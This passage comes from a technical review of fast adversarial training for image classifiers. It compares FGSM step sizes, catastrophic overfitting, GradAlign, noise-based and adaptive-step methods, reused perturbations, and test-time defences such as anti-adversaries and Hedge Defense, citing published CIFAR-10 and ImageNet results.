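If the benefit depends on the length of the perturbation, plain FGSM with a step of about 7/255 should do as well as FGSM with a random start and a step of 10/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it did. Over five runs, plain FGSM with the shorter step reached 45.35% accuracy against PGD at a strength of 8/255, and the random-start version reached 45.60%, a difference too small to be meaningful with 1,000 test images. Plain FGSM with a step of 8/255 reached only 36.35%, even though they stopped the training before it collapsed.

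A shorter step also has a drawback, because the network never trains on perturbations as large as the attacker's. The random start doesn't fully solve the problem either. With a step of 1.25 times the budget, it raised the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy against PGD was 0% at 10/255.

But length cannot be the whole explanation. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) proposed N-FGSM, which adds random noise of up to twice the budget, takes a sign step equal to the budget, and does not clip the result. If the step is roughly independent of the noise, the typical change at a budget of 8/255 is about 12/255, which is 50% larger than in plain FGSM training. N-FGSM still avoided collapse at budgets up to 16/255 in the paper's main experiments.

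A longer step needs stronger noise. With noise of up to one budget, again without clipping, PGD accuracy was 49.68% at a step of 1.25 budgets and zero at 1.5 budgets. Training without noise failed even at large step sizes, so the longer perturbation alone did not prevent the failure. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise smooths the loss around each image. If so, the safe step length depends on how close to linear the loss is, and a developer can either shorten the step or make the loss more linear.

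### Penalising changes in the gradient's direction

Andriushchenko and Flammarion straightened the loss directly with a penalty they call GradAlign. The training program computes the input gradient at the original image and again at a copy with random noise η, drawn evenly from the budget. It then adds a multiple of

1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η))

to the loss on the FGSM images. Suppose that the two gradients are (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.4). They are at right angles, so the cosine is 0 and the penalty is 1. The sign for the second pixel has also flipped, which means that a step calculated at the original image would move that pixel the wrong way near the copy. If the second gradient were (0.8, 0.2), it would be twice as large but point the same way, and there would be no penalty.

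The main difference between GradAlign and the gradient penalties discussed earlier is that GradAlign acts directly on how the gradient turns, while those penalties shrink the gradient. At a budget of 8/255, adding a penalty on the squared gradient length to FGSM training also prevented collapse, with a PGD accuracy of 46.69% compared with 47.58% for GradAlign. At 16/255, the length penalty gave 13.64%, with a standard deviation of 11 points, while GradAlign gave 28.88%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. At that budget, plain and random-start FGSM training both scored zero, and training on ten-step PGD scored 33.24%.

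GradAlign needs double backpropagation, which made training about three times slower than FGSM training. It also requires choosing the penalty's weight. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 0.2 at a budget of 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255. They picked these values on the test images, which slightly favours their method. The result does not seem very sensitive to the weight, since values from 0.25 to 4 all gave at least 26% at the larger budget. When the weight was too small, some runs collapsed.

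Certified training can have a similar effect. It computes a guaranteed bound on how much any allowed perturbation could change the network's outputs, and trains the network to keep that bound small. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that one such method prevents collapse in FGSM-style training when tuned for that purpose. They think strong noise is enough when the allowed perturbations are small, but expect larger ones to require an explicit penalty.

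### A different step for each image

Every method so far uses one step size for all images. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) found that some images are much more likely than others to cause a collapse.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a random start and a safe step of 10/255, and recorded the average length of each training image's input gradient over 30 epochs. They then trained a new network with a step of 14/255 to provoke a collapse. The loss curved first around the tenth of the images with the largest gradients, where it peaked in the middle of the perturbation budget. It curved much less around the tenth with the smallest gradients. To test whether gradient size was connected to collapse, they trained separate networks on images with large gradients and on images with small ones, using the same number of weight updates.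 None of them collapsed at a step of 10/255. As the step grew, the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed first.

Their rule therefore gives each image its own step:

α = γ / (c + √v)

Here v is a running average of the squared gradient length for that image, and γ and c are constants. On CIFAR-10, c is 0.01 and γ is 16/255 of c. An image with almost no gradient gets a step close to 16/255, which would be ruinous if every image received it. An image with a gradient of length 0.01 gets a step of 8/255, and a length of 0.03 gives 4/255.

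On a wide residual network with a random start, a fixed step led to collapse but the adaptive rule did not, even though its average step was longer (10.8/255, compared with 8/255). A long average step is evidently safe if the images most likely to make the loss nonlinear get short steps.

The full method, ATAS, also carries each perturbation over to the next epoch. Compared with an otherwise identical method that uses a fixed step, it raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.51% to 45.38%. Accuracy stayed between 45.20% and 45.60% as the method's main setting, the largest possible step, varied from 12/255 to 20/255. A fixed step does not tolerate such variation. The rule for choosing the step adds almost no computation, because the program already computes the gradient.

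SGM's raw step is proportional to the gradient, so it is largest on the images that get the shortest steps under the adaptive rule. The table compares the two methods' steps for a CIFAR-10 image, measuring each step by its Euclidean length over all 3,072 values and assuming the gradient's length has been steady.

| Length of the input gradient | SGM step, λ = 0.2 | Adaptive sign step |
|---|---|---|
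| 0.01 | 0.002 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.034 |

Because the SGM steps accumulate over epochs and the 2018 experiments used whitened images, only the opposite trends matter, not the absolute step sizes. The comparison counts against SGM's way of distributing its updates, but it does not show that SGM networks collapse. A collapsed network typically scores about as well on FGSM images as on clean ones. The SGM network on CIFAR-10 scored 66.86% on FGSM images at a strength of 0.1 and 90.48% on clean images, which doesn't fit that pattern. Only a test with PGD could determine whether the network collapsed.

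### Training with a larger budget than the attacker's

A developer might train against larger perturbations than the attacker can use, hoping for a safety margin. De Jorge and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, training networks with budgets of 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 and testing them all at 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then PGD accuracy.

| Training method | Budget 8/255 | Budget 12/255 | Budget 16/255 |
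|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 84.05 / 46.08% | 65.22 / 0.00% | 76.66 / 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.90 / 48.14% | 73.29 / 50.60% | 61.30 / 46.67% |
| N-FGSM | 80.58 / 48.12% | 71.46 / 50.23% | 63.18 / 46.46% |
| MultiGrad | 82.33 / 47.29% | 75.28 / 50.00% | 71.42 / 0.00% |
| ZeroGrad | 82.62 / 47.08% | 78.11 / 46.43% | 75.42 / 45.63% |

MultiGrad computes gradients at several random points around the image. ZeroGrad leaves pixels with negligible gradients unchanged, whereas the ordinary sign step changes them as much as any other pixel.

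Random-start training fell from 46.08% to 0% when the budget increased to 12/255. Its recommended step is 1.25 times the budget, which implies a step of 15/255, well above the range that was safe at the smaller budget. Because the step and the budget both increased, their effects can't be separated in this comparison.

With a training budget of 12/255, MultiGrad gained the most PGD accuracy, 2.7 points, but lost 7 points of clean accuracy, and it collapsed at 16/255. GradAlign reached the highest PGD accuracy in the table, a gain of about 2.5 points, but lost 8.6 points of clean accuracy. On a mixture of clean and attacked images, this change would raise GradAlign's overall accuracy only if more than about 78% of the images were attacked. GradAlign's clean and PGD accuracy were both lower at 16/255 than at 8/255. There is little reason to train with a budget well above the one expected of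 an attacker.

### How far the safe range carries over

The range of safe step sizes depends on the network. With VGG-16, an older convolutional design without shortcut connections, de Jorge and colleagues found that plain FGSM training kept 44.0% PGD accuracy at a step of 8/255 and collapsed only at 10/255. Huang and colleagues found that random-start training at its default step gave 48.99% accuracy under ten-step PGD on a ResNet-18, but only 0.01% on a wide residual network.

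The evidence on ImageNet conflicts. With a ResNet-50 and a budget of 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 20.6% PGD accuracy for plain FGSM training and 0.1% for training with a random start. de Jorge and colleagues measured 0.08% for plain FGSM and 16.49% with the random start. Neither team reports how much results vary between repeated runs at this scale, and small differences in training may determine which method fails near the edge of the safe range.

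FGSM training appears to remain stable at larger budgets when it starts from a trained network. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) adapted pretrained networks to new data by training only the constant terms in each layer or small added modules called adapters. Both approaches remained stable up to a budget of 12/255. At 16/255, training collapsed with adapters but not with the constant terms. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, had almost no PGD accuracy at a budget of only 8/255. One possible reason is that adjusting only a few weights limits how much the loss can curve.

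Whether training collapses also depends on how long it runs. GradAlign's usual weight of 0.2 prevented collapse over 30 epochs, but de Jorge and colleagues had to raise it to 0.632 for a longer schedule. A setting that prevents collapse in a short trial may therefore fail in a longer final run.

### Choosing a step and detecting collapse

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the published results support a random start with a step of 8/255 to 10/255, or plain FGSM with a step of about 7/255. For another network or data set, these values are starting points for a new sweep. The sweep should include several runs at each step size, each as long as the final training, and compare them on validation images. A step slightly shorter than the best fixed step is safer, because it lowers adversarial accuracy by only a point or two, and the best step is so close to the failing ones that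 a slightly longer step can reduce that accuracy to zero.

If the budget is too large for any fixed step to work well, the alternatives are stronger noise, an adaptive step or a gradient-alignment penalty. Noise and adaptive steps take less compute, so they are the ones to try first. *SORA* (2026) describes an adaptive rule from 2025 that sets each image's step by comparing the direction of its random noise with that of its gradient.

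Detecting a collapse takes very little computation. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch. With 128 images in a batch, an epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 batches, so the check adds less than 1% to the computation. At 40% accuracy, the sampling error is about four percentage points, much smaller than a fall to zero. Recording FGSM accuracy on the same batch makes a collapse easier to identify, because FGSM accuracy then rises as PGD accuracy falls.

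This check can use training images because a collapse destroys robustness on both training and test images. If PGD accuracy declines slowly, and only on test images, the problem is instead robust overfitting, which also affects training on multi-step PGD and is not fixed by the same remedies.

There may be some warning before the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, beforehand, the FGSM step begins to lower the loss on a few training images when it should raise it. In the invented example above, this would happen to an image once the curve at a distance of 8 dipped below its starting value of 0.30. A training program can count such images by comparing the loss before and after the step. This takes one extra forward pass per batch if the program uses a random start. The paper also reports that adding a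 penalty on these images to the loss prevents collapse with little extra computation.

If PGD accuracy collapses, the developer can go back to the weights saved before that point, but this recovers only part of the benefit. Wong and colleagues' networks trained with a step of 16/255 had 40.38% PGD accuracy with early stopping, instead of zero without it. Their clean accuracy was only 70.93%, about 13 points below that of the networks trained to the end with a step of 10/255, because training stopped long before it had converged. Restarting with a smaller step is usually better.

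## What happens when perturbations are kept between epochs?

A perturbation kept from one epoch to the next can grow stronger each time, so one gradient step per epoch can eventually produce a perturbation as strong as one made with many PGD steps. SGM doesn't limit the size of the perturbations it keeps. Three later methods keep them within a budget, and all three came close to or beat multi-step PGD training in much less time.

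### How far can a stored image drift?

After t epochs, SGM has changed a stored image by λ times the sum of its past input gradients. If no gradient is longer than G, the length of this change is at most λGt, which it reaches only if every gradient points the same way. If the directions are unrelated, the updates partly cancel and the typical length is λG√t. With λ = 0.2, G = 1 and 100 epochs, the maximum is 20 and the typical length for unrelated gradients is 2. An average MNIST image has a length of about 9.2, so gradients that kept their direction could change it by more than twice its own length. The usual budget of 0.3 per pixel allows a change of at most 8.4, well above the typical change from unrelated gradients.

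A large drift is unlikely for most MNIST images because the 2018 training runs were short. Mosca and Magoulas's published error curves for the convolutional network cover about ten epochs. A pixel value would need an average gradient of 0.25 to drift by 0.5 in that time. If all 784 pixels had gradients that large, an FGSM step of 0.01 would raise the loss by about 2, which would fool the network on most images. The SGM network classified 99.21% of test images correctly under that attack, so typical gradients must have been far smaller by the end of training.

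Images that are hard to classify can drift much faster. In the earlier example of a single-layer classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 0.90, each SGM update makes the next one larger. If the weights stay fixed, the sixth update takes the image across the decision boundary, and the updates keep growing after that. In real training the weights also change, which usually restores the correct classification. The drift is most likely to grow unchecked on an image that the network can't fit, such as one with a wrong label.

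A label becomes wrong when the image looks like another class to a person, not merely when it crosses the network's boundary. This becomes more likely as the network becomes more robust. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) attacked two robust CIFAR-10 networks with 50 small steps and a budget of 30/255. The altered images resembled the classes the networks mistook them for. If SGM made a network robust in the same way, the network's input gradients would also point towards features of other classes. Adding them up without a limit could gradually turn a cat into a dog while the stored label remained "cat".

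The training program keeps the perturbation δ separate from the original image and clips it to the budget, the maximum size allowed, after every update. This keeps δ from growing past the budget, however long training lasts.

### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues introduced a method, usually called Free, that takes both updates from one backward pass, as SGM does. It works as follows:

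1. The program adds the stored δ to a batch of images and runs one forward and backward pass.
2. It updates the weights to lower the loss.
3. It moves δ by ε along the sign of the input gradient and clips the result to the budget.
4. It repeats these steps on the same batch, m times in all, and then moves to the next batch without resetting δ.

The program divides the number of epochs by m, so the total number of weight updates stays the same as in ordinary training.

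In Free, a perturbation belongs to a position in the batch, so each new image starts with the perturbation left by the previous image in that position. Only the replays build up a perturbation for a particular image. The perturbation also retains little history, because the step size equals the budget ε. Every entry of δ is therefore −ε, 0 or +ε, and two successive gradients with the same sign at an entry set it to the same value whatever it was before.

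The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD training | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With eight replays, Free matched PGD training in a seventh of the time. On ImageNet, however, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, Free reached only 31.88% accuracy under 50-step PGD. Training on two-step PGD reached 36.35% but took three and a half times as long.

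The name "Free" also depends on a slow baseline. Ordinary training took 13 hours in these experiments, and Free took barely longer. Wong and colleagues objected that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 can take only minutes, while Free needed more than 200 epochs and 10 hours. Researchers still use Free, for example to train the robust networks in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

### Accumulating perturbations across epochs

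Free never reuses a perturbation on the same image in a later epoch. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reuse them this way in a method called ATTA, described in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They first checked whether old perturbations still work, which matters for SGM as well. They saved a network at the end of three successive epochs, made adversarial examples for each version, and tested them on the network as it was one epoch after the last save. By both their measures, transfer was above 0.93, where 1 means the examples work as well on the later network as on the one they were made for.

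They then built up perturbations through a series of saved networks, taking one step against each. On CIFAR-10, ten epochs of this raised the loss as much as 12 PGD steps against the final network. On MNIST, 40 epochs matched 35 steps.

In each epoch, ATTA starts from the stored image, takes one or more sign steps against the current network, and clips the result to within ε of the original. It trains the network on this image and stores it for the next epoch. The perturbation therefore always includes a fresh step, whereas SGM trains on an image that it last updated a whole epoch earlier. Perturbations from early in training soon lose their effect because the weights are still changing quickly, so on CIFAR-10 ATTA discards all stored perturbations every ten epochs and restarts from a little random noise.

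The next table compares ATTA with training that starts afresh each time, again on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255.

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step PGD | 93.18% | 22.30% | 435 |
| Ten-step PGD | 87.49% | 47.07% | 2,027 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.54% | 47.68% | 640 |
| ATTA, one step | 85.71% | 50.96% | 134 |
| ATTA, ten steps | 83.80% | 54.33% | 690 |

One-step ATTA was 15 times faster than ten-step PGD training, but reusing perturbations accounts for only part of the speedup. One-step PGD and one-step ATTA make the same number of passes through the network for each batch, yet ATTA took less than a third of the time. ATTA ran for only 40 epochs, while the baselines used the settings their own authors recommended. Using one step instead of ten makes training about five times faster, and the shorter schedule probably explains most of the remaining speedup.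 ATTA's lead in accuracy also shrinks under a longer attack. With 100 PGD steps, one-step ATTA scored 48.18% and ten-step PGD training 46.77%.

MNIST shows the effect of reuse more clearly. With a budget of 0.3, training on one fresh PGD step gave 15.82% accuracy under 40-step PGD, while one-step ATTA gave 96.31%. ATTA used a step of 0.01, which barely changes an image, but 30 such steps in the same direction reach the edge of the budget. ATTA never reset its perturbations on MNIST, so they could accumulate over all 60 epochs.

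### Starting points from earlier epochs

Stored perturbations can also prevent catastrophic overfitting. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tracked how often the training perturbations fooled the network over 110 epochs on CIFAR-10. The success rate dropped sharply at epoch 20 in plain FGSM training and at epoch 74 with a random start, and robustness collapsed each time. Training on two-step PGD did not collapse. Two-step PGD is effectively FGSM started from an input that is already adversarial, so they looked for a way to get such a start without an extra pass.

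Researchers have tried three ways of using earlier perturbations as starting points. The first uses the perturbations from the previous batch, which belong to different images. The second uses each image's own perturbation from the previous epoch. The third also stores a starting point for each image, but updates it using the sign of a running total of that image's past gradient signs. This total is multiplied by 0.3 at every epoch. All three methods take a new gradient-sign step from the starting point and clip the result before training on it.

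They combined these with a regulariser that penalises differences between the network's outputs at the starting point and after the step. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, first for the best saved weights and then for the final ones.

| Starting point | No regulariser | With regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 37.07 / 0.00% | 46.80 / 46.80% |
| Previous batch | 43.30 / 42.08% | 47.47 / 47.17% |
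| Previous epoch | 43.39 / 42.84% | 47.94 / 46.83% |
| Previous epoch, with running total | 43.99 / 43.26% | 49.00 / 49.00% |

Without the regulariser, reusing perturbations prevented the collapse and took no longer than a random start (51 minutes). The regulariser also prevented the collapse, even with a random start, and accounts for much of the final accuracy. Combining it with reuse added another 0.7 to 2.2 points at the best weights. The full method took 73 minutes, compared with 265 for PGD training, which reached 48.68%.

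The running total should make no difference at this setting. Each entry is the current gradient sign, +1 or −1, plus 0.3 times the previous total. The past contribution never exceeds 0.3/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.43, in magnitude, so the total always has the same sign as the current gradient unless that gradient is exactly zero. The last two rows therefore describe the same method according to the printed equations, and the gap between them must come from chance or from some detail of the code.

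*Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends this method so that earlier gradients can outweigh the newest one. It multiplies each new gradient sign by the attack's current success rate. Suppose that the rate falls from 50% to 10% and the gradient changes sign. With the same factor of 0.3, the old direction now has a weight of at least 0.15 and the new one 0.10, so the starting point keeps moving in the old direction. This helps when a collapse begins, because the newest gradients are then the least reliable.

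In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same ResNet-18 architecture on CIFAR-10 with more than 20 methods, three times each. The results support the value of stored starting points but suggest that they need not be specific to each image. The table shows five of these methods.

| Method | AutoAttack | Seconds | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 44.34% | 1,979 | 1.40 GB |
| N-FGSM (strong noise) | 47.77% | 1,941 | 1.39 GB |
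| Universal perturbation as starting point | 49.44% | 2,552 | 1.40 GB |
| Stored starting points with regulariser | 49.89% | 2,647 | 2.54 GB |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 50.49% | 7,027 | 1.39 GB |

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on many images. Starting from one worked nearly as well as storing a perturbation for every image, and needed 1.1 GB less memory. This is about the size of two arrays covering the whole training set, one for the starting points and one for the running totals. Storing these for ImageNet would take too much memory, so Jia and colleagues used only the previous-batch version there.

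*SORA* stores no perturbations. It draws fresh noise for every batch and carries forward one number, v, which measures how well the gradient at the start of the step predicts the gradient at the end. The second gradient comes from extending the weight update's backward pass to the inputs. SGM adds this gradient to the image, while SORA uses it only to limit the next batch's step size. The limit is proportional to 1/(1 − v), up to a fixed maximum, so if v rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the limit becomes five times as large unless it reaches that maximum.

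### When augmentation moves the image

Augmentation causes a problem for any method that reuses an image's own perturbation. A common scheme for CIFAR-10 adds a border of four pixels, cuts out a random 32 × 32 square and flips half of the results. This gives 81 positions and two orientations, so an image has a 1 in 162 chance of appearing in the same form in the next epoch.

A small shift of the image can reverse a stored perturbation's effect on the loss. Suppose the gradient signs along a row of pixels are +, −, +, −. If the next crop moves the image by one pixel but the perturbation stays where it was, every sign is wrong, and adding the perturbation lowers the loss instead of raising it.

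ATTA keeps each perturbation aligned with its image by reversing the augmentation. It stores each image with its border, records which crop and flip it used, and computes the perturbation on the augmented copy. It then maps the perturbation back to its place on the stored image, so the next crop cuts both together. The border increases the stored data by 56%, from 32 × 32 to 40 × 40 pixels.

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect by training one-step ATTA on CIFAR-10 in three ways.

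| Augmentation | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.53% | 41.64% |
| Used, but not reversed | 91.65% | 42.55% |
| Used and reversed | 85.71% | 50.96% |

Realigning the perturbations raised adversarial accuracy by 8.4 points. The misaligned network had the highest clean accuracy, which is consistent with training on weaker perturbations.

Free adversarial training largely avoids misaligned perturbations, because all m replays use the same augmented batch. When the next batch arrives, the perturbations no longer match its images, but the replays soon replace them. Jia and colleagues' previous-batch method doesn't try to align perturbations with images and still works, probably because it takes a new sign step before the network trains on each image.

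SGM has neither safeguard. Misalignment may be one reason its gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 vanished with augmentation, although this is an inference that Mosca and Magoulas did not test. They do not mention reversing their flips, rotations and zooms. Rotating a CIFAR image by only 5 degrees moves its edges by more than one pixel. If the program added old gradients to newly transformed images, the updates would have acted more like random noise than an attack.

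The MNIST results partly fit this explanation. The elastic distortions used there move strokes only slightly, and the augmented convolutional network kept a small gain. However, the gain may have been small because augmentation left SGM less to improve. Training SGM with reversed augmentation would help separate the two explanations. Flips can be reversed exactly, but rotations and zooms blend neighbouring pixels, so reversing them would lose some of the fine detail in each perturbation.

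## Can moving an input down the loss also defend a model?

Loss-lowering updates can help a little in training if the network also trains on adversarial examples. They have a poor record as a defence at test time. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine defences that adjust the input or the network for each test image. None of the five defences that started from a robust network made it more robust.

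### Loss-lowering examples in training

With a negative rate, SGM trains on images that its own updates have made easier. The gradient penalty derived earlier for a fresh update, (λ/2)‖g‖², changes sign. At λ = −0.2 it becomes −0.1‖g‖², so training favours a steeper loss around each image, which helps an attacker. Keeping the updates could also cause label leaking, because SGM computes them from the true label and test images don't contain them. Mosca and Magoulas recommend searching rates down to −1, but this mechanism gives no reason to expect a negative rate to improve robustness.

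Loss-lowering examples are more useful as a source of training targets. TRADES, a common variant of PGD training, lowers the loss on clean images and penalises any difference between the network's outputs on a clean image and on its adversarial version. This penalty can reinforce mistakes when the network misclassifies the clean image. If the network gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.55 for "dog" and 0.40 for "cat", the penalty pulls the output on the adversarial version towards "dog" as well. A small step down the loss might change the probabilities to 0.30 for "dog" and 0.65 for "cat", in which case the output on the shifted image is a better target for the adversarial version.

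Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, call such shifted images inverse adversarial examples. The basic way to make them is PGD with a minus sign, so that each step lowers the loss, within a budget of 4/255. The network then trains to lower

L(θ, x′, y) + w KL(p, f(x′)),

where x′ is an ordinary ten-step PGD adversarial example with a budget of 8/255, f(x′) is the network's output on it, and p is the output on the inverse example. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and w is a weight. The first term is plain PGD training, so descent only supplies the target in the second.

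Making an inverse example for each image takes almost as long as making the adversarial one. Dong and colleagues therefore keep one shared pattern per class. They add it to every image of that class and update it with one sign step per batch. They also average p over epochs, giving the old value a weight of 0.9, and add a term that keeps the shifted image's internal features away from those of the adversarial example. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 second.

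| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.80 / 47.68% | 57.39 / 23.18% | 92.46 / 46.07% |
| TRADES | 82.45 / 48.88% | 54.36 / 23.14% | 90.63 / 52.62% |
| With inverse examples | 85.01 / 49.11% | 59.55 / 25.73% | 93.28 / 52.45% |

Training with inverse examples gave the highest clean accuracy on all three datasets and the highest adversarial accuracy on two. On CIFAR-10, it beat TRADES by only 0.2 points under attack, but by 2.6 points in clean accuracy, and an epoch took 2.20 minutes instead of 2.57. TRADES did better against attacks stronger than 8/255, so part of the gain is a shift of robustness from large perturbations to small ones.

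It is less clear how much of this comes from the descent itself. With shared patterns but without the averaging and the feature term, accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.63%, no better than PGD training. Averaging the targets raised it to 48.83%. The published breakdown does not include a network that averages its outputs on unaltered images, and such a network might have gained just as much.

Dong and colleagues also added inverse examples to FGSM-style training. At a budget of 8/255, they raised the accuracy of N-FGSM, which starts from strong noise, from 48.24% to 49.84% under AutoAttack and by 1.6 points on clean inputs. Each epoch took about 18% longer. Random-start FGSM gained only 0.16 points under attack. At 10/255, its accuracy under attack fell to 0.00% with or without inverse examples, so adding them did not prevent catastrophic overfitting.

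### Choosing a direction without the true label

A deployed classifier doesn't have the true label, so it can't compute the gradient of the usual loss. Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat until the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "cat" 0.4. Moving the image down the loss for "cat" would correct the prediction, but that requires knowing the true label. Moving it down the loss for the predicted label, "dog", makes the mistake worse. Moving it up the loss for "dog" would correct the mistake, but the same rule would push every correctly classified image away from its true label.

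The developer must choose one rule for all images without knowing which ones an attacker has altered. Published defences have based this rule on the predicted label, all the labels together, or the network's uncertainty.

### Anti-adversaries

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, use the predicted label. Their method adds a layer in front of a trained classifier and needs no retraining. The classifier first predicts a label ŷ for the incoming image x. Starting from γ = 0, the layer then repeats

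γ ← γ − α sign(∇L(θ, x + γ, ŷ)),

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the image, and the classifier's output on x + γ becomes the final prediction. They used two steps with α = 0.15. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel value can therefore move by up to 0.30, or about 76 grey levels, and the algorithm does not clip the change to a budget. The person using the system never needs to see the altered image.

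The reported gains were large. One base network was trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. The layer raised this network's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 60.53% to 79.21% and left its clean accuracy at 88.25%. The average gain over five robust networks was about 19 points. For an ordinarily trained network, accuracy rose from 4.8% to 72.7% under a 10,000-query attack that uses only the network's outputs.

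The rule itself gives no reason to expect a gain in robustness. The layer raises the network's confidence in whichever label it already predicts, so if the network classifies an altered image of a cat as a dog, the layer strengthens that mistake. Apart from occasional numerical errors, the final label is the same as the base network's, so any image that fools the base network also fools the defended one. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge this, but they regard an attacker with full knowledge of the layer as the least realistic case and consider the gains against other attackers worthwhile.

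Those gains come from making adversarial examples harder to find. An attack such as PGD lowers the network's confidence a little at a time. The layer restores the confidence after every change, so the loss appears flat and the attack has no useful gradient to follow. This is a form of gradient masking. An attacker who has a copy of the base network can attack that instead.

Even without a copy, an attacker can bypass the layer by ignoring confidence. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, with 10,000 queries per image. The AWP network's accuracy under attack was 66.6% both with and without the layer. When they attacked the base network with PGD and gave the resulting images to the defended network, both networks had 63.7% accuracy.

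### Hedge Defense

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) observed in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* that many adversarial examples are fragile. Adding random noise to images that fool a TRADES network lowered the success rate of Square Attack from 40.55% to 32.21%. Attacks that stop as soon as the label changes leave the image just over the decision boundary, where a small change can move it back. PGD examples were harder to undo, so Wu and colleagues looked for a more effective perturbation than random noise.

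Their method, Hedge Defense, ascends the loss for all C classes at once. It looks for the image x″ within 8/255 of the incoming image that maximises

Σ꜀ L(θ, x″, c), for c = 1 to C,

using a random start and 20 sign steps of 4/255. This sum is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, so ascending it moves the image towards a more confident prediction. An ascent on the total loss is thus usually a descent on the loss for some class, and the defence depends on its being the true one.

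Wu and colleagues argue that it often is, because adversarial training flattens the loss for the true class and leaves the false classes easier to dislodge. They illustrate this with a linear model of two classes in which the update pushes an attacked image back where it came from. However, that model replaces cross-entropy with the negative of each class's score and leaves out the rule that probabilities add up to 1. With two classes and cross-entropy, the sum is

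−ln p − ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises on both sides. If the altered cat has a probability of 0.6 for "dog", the sum is 1.43, and it rises to 2.41 as that probability grows to 0.9. Small steps up the sum therefore confirm the mistake, exactly as an anti-adversary would. Only the random start, or a step that overshoots, could carry the image back across the boundary.

With more classes, the update can sometimes correct the prediction. In the gradient of the sum, each class's score has a weight of Cp − 1, where C is the number of classes and p is the class's probability. With ten classes and probabilities of 0.5 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat", the weights are 4 and 3, so the update raises both scores and lowers those of unlikely classes. "Cat" can overtake "dog" if its score responds more strongly to the change in the image.

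Wu and colleagues reported gains on every robust network in their main comparison. The table shows two of them, each attacked with a budget of 8/255. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands all nine of their attacks.

| Network and defence | Clean | AutoAttack | Worst of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest network, undefended | 91.10% | 66.16% | 66.15% |
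| Random noise | 90.82% | 67.76% | 66.24% |
| Hedge Defense | 90.62% | 72.66% | 68.61% |
| TRADES, undefended | 84.92% | 53.09% | 53.06% |
| Random noise | 84.69% | 54.51% | 53.02% |
| Hedge Defense | 83.99% | 61.28% | 56.21% |

The gain on the strongest network shrinks from 6.5 points under AutoAttack to 2.5 in the last column. Wu and colleagues generated all of these adversarial examples against the undefended network because including the defence made the attacks much weaker. They report that the method was also effective against attacks designed to account for it.

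Croce and colleagues found two faults in this test. First, AutoAttack's standard code returns the original image when it fails to fool the network, so Hedge Defense received many clean images instead of attacked ones. Second, the defence-aware attack did not account for the random start. They corrected the first fault by passing on the most damaging perturbation found, whether or not it had fooled the base network. To correct the second, they attacked a shortened, five-step version of the defence, averaged the gradients over four random starts, and tested the resulting images on the full version.

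Hedge Defense lowered accuracy from 63.0% to 61.0% on a network from the same research group as Wu and colleagues' strongest network. On two other robust networks, accuracy stayed at 59.2% on one and rose from 45.0% to 45.2% on the other. Each test used 1,000 images, so the drop on the first network is only about 20 images. These results suggest that Hedge Defense has no clear effect on robustness.

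The defence clearly adds computation, because one prediction takes 21 forward and 20 backward passes. Wu and colleagues suggest that a defender needs only as much computation as the attacker. But the defender has to do it for every image that arrives, not just the ones an attacker would consider worth attacking.

### Lowering the network's uncertainty

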